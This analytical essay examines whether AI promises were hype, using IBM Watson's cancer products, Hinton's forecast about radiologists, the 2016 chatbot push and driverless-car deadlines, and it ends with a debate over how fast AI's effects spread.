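Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, explained how Watson worked using a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974. Watson analysed the clue's grammar, searched a large store of text and produced several hundred candidate answers. It then looked for passages supporting the best candidates, and more than 50 programs scored this evidence. One passage reported that Ford had pardoned Nixon. A program that counts matching words can't choose between the two names, but another compared the grammar of the clue and the passage, and gave Nixon the higher score. A statistical model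 combined all the scores to estimate how likely each answer was to be right, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the top answer's estimate was high enough.

The quiz-show version of Watson did not use deep learning, though people often count Watson as a failure of it. Its ranking relied on several stages of logistic regression, a much older statistical method that turns a set of scores into a probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson’s DeepQA Architecture*. IBM added deep learning to the commercial version in July 2015, according to Physics Today's *IBM adds deep-learning capability to Watson* (2015). MIT Technology Review listed the new features as translation, speech-to-text and text-to-speech, none of which chooses a cancer treatment. Watson's failure in medicine is therefore weak evidence about neural networks and much better evidence about how a large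 company promoted AI after 2012.

In 2010 Ferrucci and his colleagues named health care as one of several fields where question-answering software could support professionals, and they wrote that the quiz would not settle the wider problem. IBM's marketing was bolder. About two years after the win, an interview in Scientific American described Watson as in the "final stages of learning the details of cancer". A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reported that a sales representative said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to treatment.

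Watson's success at Jeopardy! was a poor guide to how well it would help doctors treat cancer. A quiz clue has one right answer, which somebody has usually written down, but a doctor whose patient still has cancer after six rounds of chemotherapy may have no such answer to look up.

### The project in Houston

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center started one of the first medical projects with Watson in 2012. Its Oncology Expert Advisor was supposed to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients to help doctors advise on care and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). IBM stopped supporting the project in September 2016.

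The university's auditors found that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on its Watson project and skirted procurement rules, The Cancer Letter reported in *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). According to Ars Technica, about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultancy PwC to write a business plan. The hospital had agreed most of the contracts without competitive bidding, and it paid invoices whether or not it had received the services. It also spent donations that had not yet arrived, which left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

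The audit examined the project's management, so it doesn't show whether Watson gave good advice. Hospital staff told the auditors that an internal pilot on lung cancer had been nearly 90% accurate. But MD Anderson had since changed its electronic records system, and the project's leaders had not updated Watson to work with the new one. The project's head, Lynda Chin, had bypassed the hospital's usual process for approving IT projects, on the grounds that this was research. According to the trade magazine MM&M, IBM maintained that the tool agreed with experts 90% of the time and "could have been deployed".

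Some of the project's problems would have remained even with better management. Chin told STAT that medical records were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and that teaching a machine to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought". The project also had too few patients to learn from, because even 10,000 people with lung cancer is a small number once researchers divide them into groups that respond differently to each drug. IBM and the hospital had overestimated what the software could do with real records, and their mismanagement then made things worse.

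### What Watson for Oncology had learned

IBM built a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. IBM charged hospitals $200 to $1,000 per patient. Someone at the hospital entered the patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". The software displayed the treatment it recommended in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red, along with relevant articles.

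IBM's executives told customers that this advice drew on data from real patients. But STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that, for each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, or patients they had made up. STAT had seen parts of two presentations that Andrew Norden, Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, gave in June and July 2017. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. The doctors decided which treatment was right for each case, so the software reproduced their preferences. It had not learned from thousands of records which patients lived longer, and its recommendations did not come from the articles it displayed.

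Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that real records can reflect outdated care, and that made-up cases allow a wider range of treatments. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it does not excuse IBM for describing a different one. About two months before STAT published the documents, a senior IBM executive was still saying that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data".

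Norden's slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one case, the software recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that the case was a system test and that no real patient had received the advice. The documents do not mention harm to any patient.

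IBM relied mostly on studies of how often the product agreed with local doctors as evidence that it worked. Agreement was about 33% in an unpublished Danish study and as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere. But high agreement may only mean that local doctors practise much like the New York specialists. Norden wrote that the studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and warned that a rigorous study could embarrass IBM or seriously damage its business.

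Watson for Oncology may have helped where doctors had little expertise. A hospital in Mongolia's capital employed no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the system's advice nearly 100% of the time, according to a manager at the hospital's parent company. Advice from New York specialists could well be better than a generalist's guess. However, as of 2017 IBM had not completed any studies of the system's effect on patients, so nobody knew how much it helped them.

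This was hype in the strict sense, because IBM's executives were far more confident in public than the company's own evidence justified. In June 2017, the same month as Norden's first presentation, the head of Watson Health told STAT that she would "have a revolt" if she took the product away from doctors. The main error was about capability, because the software could not discover better treatments from patient data. Being early does not excuse IBM, since it was already charging hospitals for the product.

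IBM formed Watson Health in 2015 and spent $4 billion buying health data companies, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. IBM did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion.

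### Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Hinton told an audience, "People should stop training radiologists now." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. He called it "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better" than radiologists, because it would get much more experience. He allowed that it "might be ten years", but thought there were "plenty of radiologists already". His confidence about medical images had some basis, since his group had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

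The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in 2026. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes for diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by more than a third in that time, so the real increase was about a tenth. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 400 radiologists at its main site in Rochester, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

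AI tools multiplied over the same period. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all the medical AI devices it had cleared. Yet only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, according to a 2024 estimate.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton knew a great deal about what AI could do, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work, which was outside his field.

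### What radiologists do besides reading scans

A 2012 study followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, reviewing orders, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, the hospitals would still need 64% of the radiologists' hours.

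This explains why the profession survived but not why it grew, since losing more than a third of the work would still be a disaster for radiologists. The study is old and covers only hospital staff, and doctors who read scans remotely probably spend much more of their day on images.

Software took over only a small part of interpreting scans. Most models detect a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist reading the same scan also notices broken ribs and calcium in the arteries, which would take two more models. About 60% of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these conditions account for a minority of American scans.

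### Accuracy in ordinary hospitals

Hinton's prediction came true on narrow tests within about a year. CheXNet, a neural network released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. But Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals. Hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. Developers also tend to leave blurred images and doubtful diagnoses out of their training sets, though radiologists have to deal with both. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

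Developers often do not test for this problem. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital.

Doctors may also behave differently when they can rely on software. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) with an early computer aid found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without it found 68%. The gap was widest when the software missed a cancer, apparently because the lack of a warning reassured doctors.

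By 2010, American radiologists were using software aids on about 74% of mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid them an extra $7 for each use from 2001 until 2018. A study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics had already found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. These aids were far more primitive than today's neural networks, but their history is a good reason to want trials in ordinary screening before believing a benchmark.

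### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Modern AI has now had such a trial, called MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

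The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. A better screening method should result in fewer of them.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
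| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is below the 20% limit, the trial succeeded, though narrowly. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Yet ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI-supported screening reduces them by 12%.

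The gain in sensitivity is better supported, but it also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to show which are which.

AI support cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44% in the trial, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. Most of the saving came from dropping the second reading, so it would probably be much smaller in a country such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The trial used only one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

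At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test the software on its own. Gommers said that the results do not support replacing staff. The trial is strong evidence that, a decade after Hinton spoke, AI can take over part of a reading task in ordinary screening. It is still unknown whether AI can do the whole task better than a radiologist.

### Why hospitals kept hiring

American rules make it hard to remove the radiologist even where the software performs well. Most tools are assistive, meaning a doctor must read the scan and sign the report. Makers of these tools need to show only that the tools match products already on the market. To get FDA clearance for an autonomous tool, the maker must also show that the tool will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. A retrained model needs new approval.

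Insurers are even more cautious. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and one software fault could harm many patients at once. Some policies therefore cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR, a system that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few autonomous tools on the market. Its maker accepts liability, provided clinics follow the instructions exactly.

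Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece from a company in the business, disputes this. Katz may be right about some screening work, but rules are only part of the obstacle. An insurer has good evidence for worrying about a model's accuracy in a new hospital. Payment rules don't always hold AI back, since Medicare's $7 payment helped spread the mammography aids that did not work.

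Demand for scans can also grow when they become cheaper or faster. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and no radiologist lost a job. Between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals went digital, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60%. Scanners were improving at the same time, so the switch to digital images doesn't explain the whole increase.

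If AI halved the time radiologists spend on interpretation, that work would fall from 36% to 18% of their original hours. With the other work for each scan unchanged, each scan would take 82% of the hours it took before. Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before if they did only 22% more scans.

Gans concludes that because such an exposed profession is thriving, we should be more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. This goes too far, because radiologists had a legal duty to sign reports, did many other tasks, and faced growing demand for their work. A job without these protections could be much more vulnerable to equally good software.

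### Was Hinton only too early?

In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

A year later Hinton was harder on himself. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview from June, he called his forecast "a bad prediction" and said he had not expected cheaper interpretation to lead to more scans. He had also known too little about the work. His model of a radiologist was a former student who did not much like people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton admitted he had been "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He gave no date this time, which makes the new forecast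 much harder to check.

Geoffrey Hinton was right about AI's ability to detect many single findings, but wrong that it would handle the full range of images within five years. He may still prove right that AI can eventually do the whole task. But if hospitals had followed his advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, they would have run short in the 2020s, even if AI goes on to read every scan in 2040.

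Hinton could have avoided this mistake at the time. Soon afterwards, Gans and his co-authors looked into radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines*. They found the forecast about diagnosis compelling, but listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine when a doctor has information it lacks.

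## Is a promise hype if it comes true late?

A promise that comes true late can still have been hype, because whether it was hype depends on how much its author knew when making it. Hinton's forecast about radiologists may yet come true long after its deadline, and two other promises from 2016 have already come at least partly true. Microsoft and Facebook promoted chatbots as a replacement for apps, and several companies said driverless cars would be common by about 2021. The chatbots disappointed people within a year, and the cars missed their dates. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots, and driverless taxis carry passengers in more than a dozen American cities.

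Whether a company kept such a promise depends on which part one checks. A complete promise states what will be done, by when, by whom and how.

### The chatbots of 2016

*Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), the transcript of a Microsoft developer conference that March, records how the company's chief executive introduced the idea. Nadella said that talking to computers could have "as profound an impact as the previous platform shifts", such as the web and the touchscreen. Instead of hunting through websites and apps, people would call on bots, which were "like new applications". He said that it was still the very early days, and his only indication of timing was "the years to come". In a demonstration, Microsoft's assistant Cortana detected that a user was planning a trip to Dublin, brought a hotel chain's bot into the chat and passed on the dates, and the user booked a room in two steps.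 Four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) described a future in which "bots are the new apps".

Facebook opened its Messenger service to bots in April. According to MakeUseOf's summary, Facebook argued that apps were bloated and nobody was installing new ones, so businesses should meet customers in a program they already used every day. Some of the uses it suggested were modest, such as the weather updates, receipts and shipping notifications listed in Naked Security's *Facebook or Google* (2017). But according to The Register's *Confirmed* (2017), Mark Zuckerberg also implied that bots would take over work from a company's human staff.

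Most of these bots combined a script with intent matching. The developer of a hotel bot would list the things a customer might want, such as booking or cancelling a room, and write some sample sentences for each. When a message came in, the software picked the intent whose samples were most like the message and looked for details such as a city and a date. A script then asked for whatever was missing. Many bots had only the script and a row of buttons. Intent matching works for "a room in Dublin on Friday", but it fails when a customer wants somewhere quieter than last time, near the church where her sister is getting married, because the developer never listed that kind of request.

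Small errors also add up in a scripted conversation. If a request takes five steps and the bot gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete only about 33% of requests (0.8⁵). In early 2017, Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* reported a similar result for Facebook's bots, which had a 70% failure rate, meaning they could handle only 30% of requests without a person's help.

#### Tay and M

Microsoft's Tay, a different kind of bot, imitated a teenager on Twitter and learned from what people wrote to it, so users quickly taught it to post racist messages. Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage* attributes this to a failure to filter what the bot learned from. The posts appeared the week before Nadella's speech, in which he admitted that Tay was "not up to this mark".

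Facebook's own assistant, M, came much closer to what the companies were promising, but only because people did much of the work. Facebook launched it in 2015, with hired customer service staff stepping in when the software got stuck. M could send parrots to a rival newsroom and draw pictures on request, though humans drew them, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. Fortune (2015) already recognized that this arrangement would not scale to Messenger's 700 million users. Facebook hoped the software would learn from the staff's replies, but M only reached about 2,000 people in California, according to ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant*.

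Facebook closed M in January 2018. It told CNNMoney that it had started the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant" (*Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, 2018). Facebook did learn from M that people liked an assistant they could ask for anything. It also learned, months before it opened Messenger to other companies' bots, that software could not yet do the job alone.

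#### The retreat

By September 2016 developers had built more than 30,000 Messenger bots, up from 11,000 in July, but The Verge reported that people found them much less useful than advertised. David Marcus, who ran Messenger (not the critic Gary Marcus), conceded that two weeks had probably not been enough time for developers to build good bots before the launch, and called the project "a long journey". The fashion retailer Everlane, one of the first partners, gave up its bot in early 2017 and went back to email. That April, Facebook tried to revive the bots with less emphasis on conversation (Glaser, 2017, *Less chat, more info*).

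### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In October 2025 Altman said that 800 million people used it every week. On the same day OpenAI began letting companies such as Booking.com, Expedia and Spotify offer their services inside the chat, which is very close to the hotel booking that Microsoft had demonstrated nine years earlier. Bots have not replaced apps, which people still open all the time. But the broader promise, that people would get things done by telling a computer what they want in ordinary language, has largely come true.

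The promise came true by another method. ChatGPT's developers did not have to list intents, because a large language model can respond to requests that nobody anticipated. OpenAI trained the model on an enormous amount of text and then refined it using answers that people had written and ranked. Facebook had also wanted its assistant, M, to learn from the staff's answers, so that part of its plan was sound. But Facebook lacked a model that had already learned most of what it needed from text.

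OpenAI also delivered the promised kind of assistant before Microsoft and Facebook did. Microsoft benefited, because it had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and put one of OpenAI's models into its search engine in February 2023. It retired the Cortana app for Windows later that year. Facebook's parent company, Meta, added an assistant based on its own language model to Messenger in September 2023.

In 2016 it was reasonable to say that people would one day talk to computers this way. But Microsoft and Facebook were also telling businesses to build bots at once, when Microsoft had just withdrawn Tay and Facebook was still paying people to answer for M. That was hype, even though a different technology succeeded six years later.

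### Driverless cars

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it made would have the hardware for full self-driving. *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware* (Burgess, 2016) listed eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a radar, and said the software would not arrive until 2017. The company promised a level of safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver", according to *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware* (Ferris, 2016). Musk set a goal of a fully autonomous demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, though he said that checking the software and getting regulators' approval would take time. Tesla did not make the drive that year. In 2019 Musk said there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road in 2020.

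Other companies named dates. In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. A month later Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that autonomous vehicles would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

#### Where robotaxis are in late 2026

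Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs the leading robotaxi service. It opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg estimates reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for the ten largest fleets total about 3,600.

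In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analysed detailed data that California publishes. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. The service still has clear limits. From July to September, nearly 48% of the miles its cars drove had no passenger aboard. The company had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July. Its remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides, though some of those cars were empty. Waymo therefore relies on human help, as M did, but far less often.

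Tesla is well behind. In August 2026 its robotaxis in Austin finally appeared to be running without safety monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By December the fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla did not say whether the 10 million miles in that title include trips with a human supervisor, so they can't be compared directly with the 200 million Waymo had driven by August. Musk's current pay package includes a target of a million robotaxis, the number he had promised for 2020.

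Private owners are still waiting for cars that drive unsupervised. At the end of November, customers receiving a new version of Tesla's driving software still had to watch the road. The company's head of AI now expects customers' cars to drive unsupervised "somewhere around Q2 next year", according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Tesla also hopes to sell its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private buyers before the end of 2026. Dow (2026) objects in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not yet be able to use it.

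### Scoring the four parts

| | Microsoft and Facebook: bots | Tesla: self-driving for owners | Lyft: robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Largely kept for conversation; bots have not replaced apps | Not kept; owners must still supervise | Driverless rides exist, but are a small share of the total |
| By when | No firm date | 2017 for the software; missed | 2021; missed |
| By whom | OpenAI first, then both companies | Tesla, in its own taxis only | Mainly Waymo |
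| By what method | Not scripts and intents, but large language models | Not with the hardware in the older cars | Fleets of shared cars, as promised |

The row for what was promised is the hardest to score, because the answer depends on quantity. A promise that some company would offer driverless taxis by 2021 would have come true, because Waymo had a service near Phoenix. But Lyft promised that driverless cars would provide most of its rides by then. Lyft gave more than 200 million rides in a single quarter of 2025, and Waymo gave 4.08 million in California in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's rides in other cities add far too few to close the gap. Five years after the deadline, most of Lyft's promise is still unmet.

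The choice of method explains much of the difference between Waymo and Tesla. Waymo's cars use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and Tesla decided against it. Fortune (2016) noted that leaving it out could keep Tesla's costs down in the short term. Tesla's robotaxis now show that a car can carry passengers without lidar, at least in a few cities. Tesla failed with the narrower method it had sold to its customers, which was to use new software to make the cars they already owned drive themselves.

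### Does the date matter?

One view is that a missed date is a broken promise, because people have acted on the date. Investors who fund a company that says its product is three years away might refuse if it said ten. A taxi driver who believed Lyft in 2016 might have left the trade and given up years of work for nothing. On this view, a company can't use a date to win support and then call the date unimportant when it passes.

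The opposite view is that the direction of a promise matters more than its date. Engineers are often late, and a useful invention stays useful for decades after people have forgotten the delay. A city planner who expected robotaxis in 2021 was wrong by some years, but was still better prepared than one who expected them never to work. Todd found that the near-term promises of AI company leaders have tended to come true within about a year of the deadline, which is a small error for most purposes.

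The owners of older Teslas are a hard case for anyone who thinks the date is secondary. From early 2019 to early 2023 Tesla built its cars with a computer called Hardware 3. About four million cars have it, and some owners paid between $8,000 and $15,000 extra for self-driving, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting in December. In April 2026 Musk admitted that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability". He told investors, as The Driven (2026) reported, that Tesla had once thought it would be enough, but that it has only an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. (Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a computer can move data in and out of its memory.)

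Even if Tesla meets its new date in 2027, these cars will not drive themselves without a new computer and new cameras. Electrek (2026) reported that Musk spoke in April of setting up "micro factories" to fit them. In October Tesla skipped a shareholder's question about when owners would hear of a plan. In December Musk agreed that owners could transfer their purchase to a new car at a discount, but gave no amount, date or conditions. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reported that lawsuits were looming. An owner who bought in 2019 has already used up much of the car's life, so Tesla's being right that cars were moving toward self-driving does not make up for the delay.

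This case supports taking dates seriously, but it doesn't show that every missed date is equally bad. If Tesla had delivered the software two years late and it had worked on Hardware 3, most owners would have had most of what they paid for. Owners lost so much because cars wear out and because the computers in theirs were inadequate. The harm from a delay depends on how long the people who relied on the promise can wait.

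The Messenger bots don't fit either view well. Whatever Everlane spent on its bot was of little use by 2022, because a language model doesn't need the old scripts. Microsoft was wrong about the method too, but it had the money to buy a share in the company that found a better one. A shop with a failed bot could not do that, so the right direction was worth a great deal to Microsoft and almost nothing to the shop. The view that a missed date is a broken promise doesn't account for the shop's loss either, because Nadella had not given a date, and a company can persuade others to spend money too early without giving one.

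Tesla's claim about its hardware was an exaggeration from the start, regardless of the dates the company later missed. Nobody had yet written software that could drive a car safely everywhere, so nobody could know how powerful a computer that software would need. Musk may have believed what he said, but he had too little evidence to sell it as a feature of the car.

### Forecasts without a date

Suppose someone forecasts that cars will one day drive themselves everywhere. If they don't by 2030, they still might later, so no one can ever prove the forecast false. A person who makes ten such forecasts will have only successes and forecasts that are still open. No one can calculate a fair Brier score from that record, because the score needs failed forecasts, counted as 0, as well as successful ones, counted as 1.

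An undated forecast can be very likely to come true and still be nearly useless. If an invention has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 40% for ten years and 92% for 50, and it approaches certainty as n grows. A forecaster could say with complete confidence that the invention is coming, but this would barely help a carmaker decide whether to build a factory this decade. Tesla's website describes its planned Robovan, a driverless vehicle for larger groups, as "coming soon", which sets no date after which it would be overdue.

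A promise without a deadline can still fail if it says who will keep it or how. Tesla's statement that its cars had the necessary hardware could be proved wrong without a deadline, because it named a particular method and engineers could find out that it didn't work. A promise that names a company fails if the company closes. Only a forecast that leaves out who, how and when can never fail. A prediction that something will never happen can be refuted by one success but never confirmed by waiting.

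## Does slow practical benefit show that capability claims were hype?

Slow practical benefit does not by itself show that claims about AI's abilities were hype. A system can do everything its makers say and still take years to help anyone, because companies have to build products around it, people have to learn to use them, and the rest of the work may not speed up. But a long delay can also mean that the system never worked as well as its makers said. To tell which happened, we first need to know what they claimed.

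### Five kinds of claim

A claim about AI can concern a benchmark score, reliability, a working product, adoption or economic effects. The table gives an example of each for a model that fixes software bugs.

| What the claim is about | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | The model fixes 80% of the faults in a test set | A lower score on a rerun, or answers that leaked into the training data |
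| Reliability | It fixes the same kind of fault every time | Failures on repeated tries or slightly altered faults |
| A working product | Programmers finish sooner with it | A trial in which they don't |
| Adoption | Programmers use it for most of their work | Records of how many hours they use it |
| Effects on the economy | It raises national economic growth | National statistics, after enough time |

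Any of these claims can be true while the ones below it are false, yet people often use evidence against one to attack another. The record demand for American radiologists is good evidence against Hinton's forecast about their jobs, but it doesn't show that neural networks were bad at finding pneumonia on X-rays. People also wrongly use evidence for one claim to support another, as when someone cites a benchmark score as proof that a product will save a hospital money.

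Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The index ranking and the test result can both be correct, because an employee's job includes much that benchmarks leave out.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be both normal and important. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades.

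Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from innovation, which is building products with those methods. Adoption comes later, when people and organisations decide to use the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so fast progress in methods is weak evidence of fast adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because benefits and harms come from using a system, not from developing it.

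Their argument does not support the claim that slow adoption shows the models are weak. If even technologies that work take decades to spread, the first few years will bring small benefits whether or not the capability claims were accurate.

In November 2026 the two launched a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In a paper setting out its position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. In their view, many AI chief executives take the technology seriously and ignore the bottlenecks, while people who defend existing professions and institutions do the reverse.

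Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect a superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and critics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the critics about the trials but think the critics should also ask whether trials could be made faster.

Greatly speeding up one stage of a job may shorten the whole job only slightly. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, of which researchers spend three finding the molecule and nine testing it. If AI found the molecule instantly, the drug would still take nine years. Someone who looked only at the total time would see it fall by a quarter, and might conclude that the claims about AI were exaggerated even though AI had done its part perfectly. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the original time, which can never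 fall below 1 − *s*.

### Can capable AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

The opposing view is that AI will take over the other stages too, so *s* will keep growing. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* defends this view against Narayanan and Kapoor. The project is a forecasting group that expects AI to start a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years.

Its first argument is that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to cautious institutions, such as hospitals that bought software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Buying this software takes meetings, contracts and staff training. But a doctor can use ChatGPT without asking anyone, and the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. A general assistant fits into existing work much as a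 human assistant would, so it needs far less preparation than older software.

The second argument is that AI companies, which face little regulation and are very good at using AI, could use it to build better AI without waiting for anyone else. This would produce a superintelligence able to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

The adoption figures are weaker than they look because they count people, not hours. A doctor who asked ChatGPT one question may count as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this point with an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that the hours will rise quickly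 anyway. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how much those doctors' decisions improved.

Whether AI can remove a bottleneck depends largely on what causes it. AI can speed up thinking and paperwork much more easily than it can shorten a wait or win people's consent. In mathematics, human checking could have delayed the results of 2026, but a computer checked many of them in Lean. Medicine is harder because a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, no matter how well it is designed. AI might find an earlier sign that predicts survival, but researchers would still have to follow patients to confirm it.

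### A good score and a reliable system

Unreliable models can delay a product even if every published benchmark score is correct. *Humanity's First Exam* illustrates this with easy questions on which even the best models fell short when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, arranged the questions in 136 groups of four closely related ones, which might differ in names or picture layout. Each model answered every question six times without outside tools.

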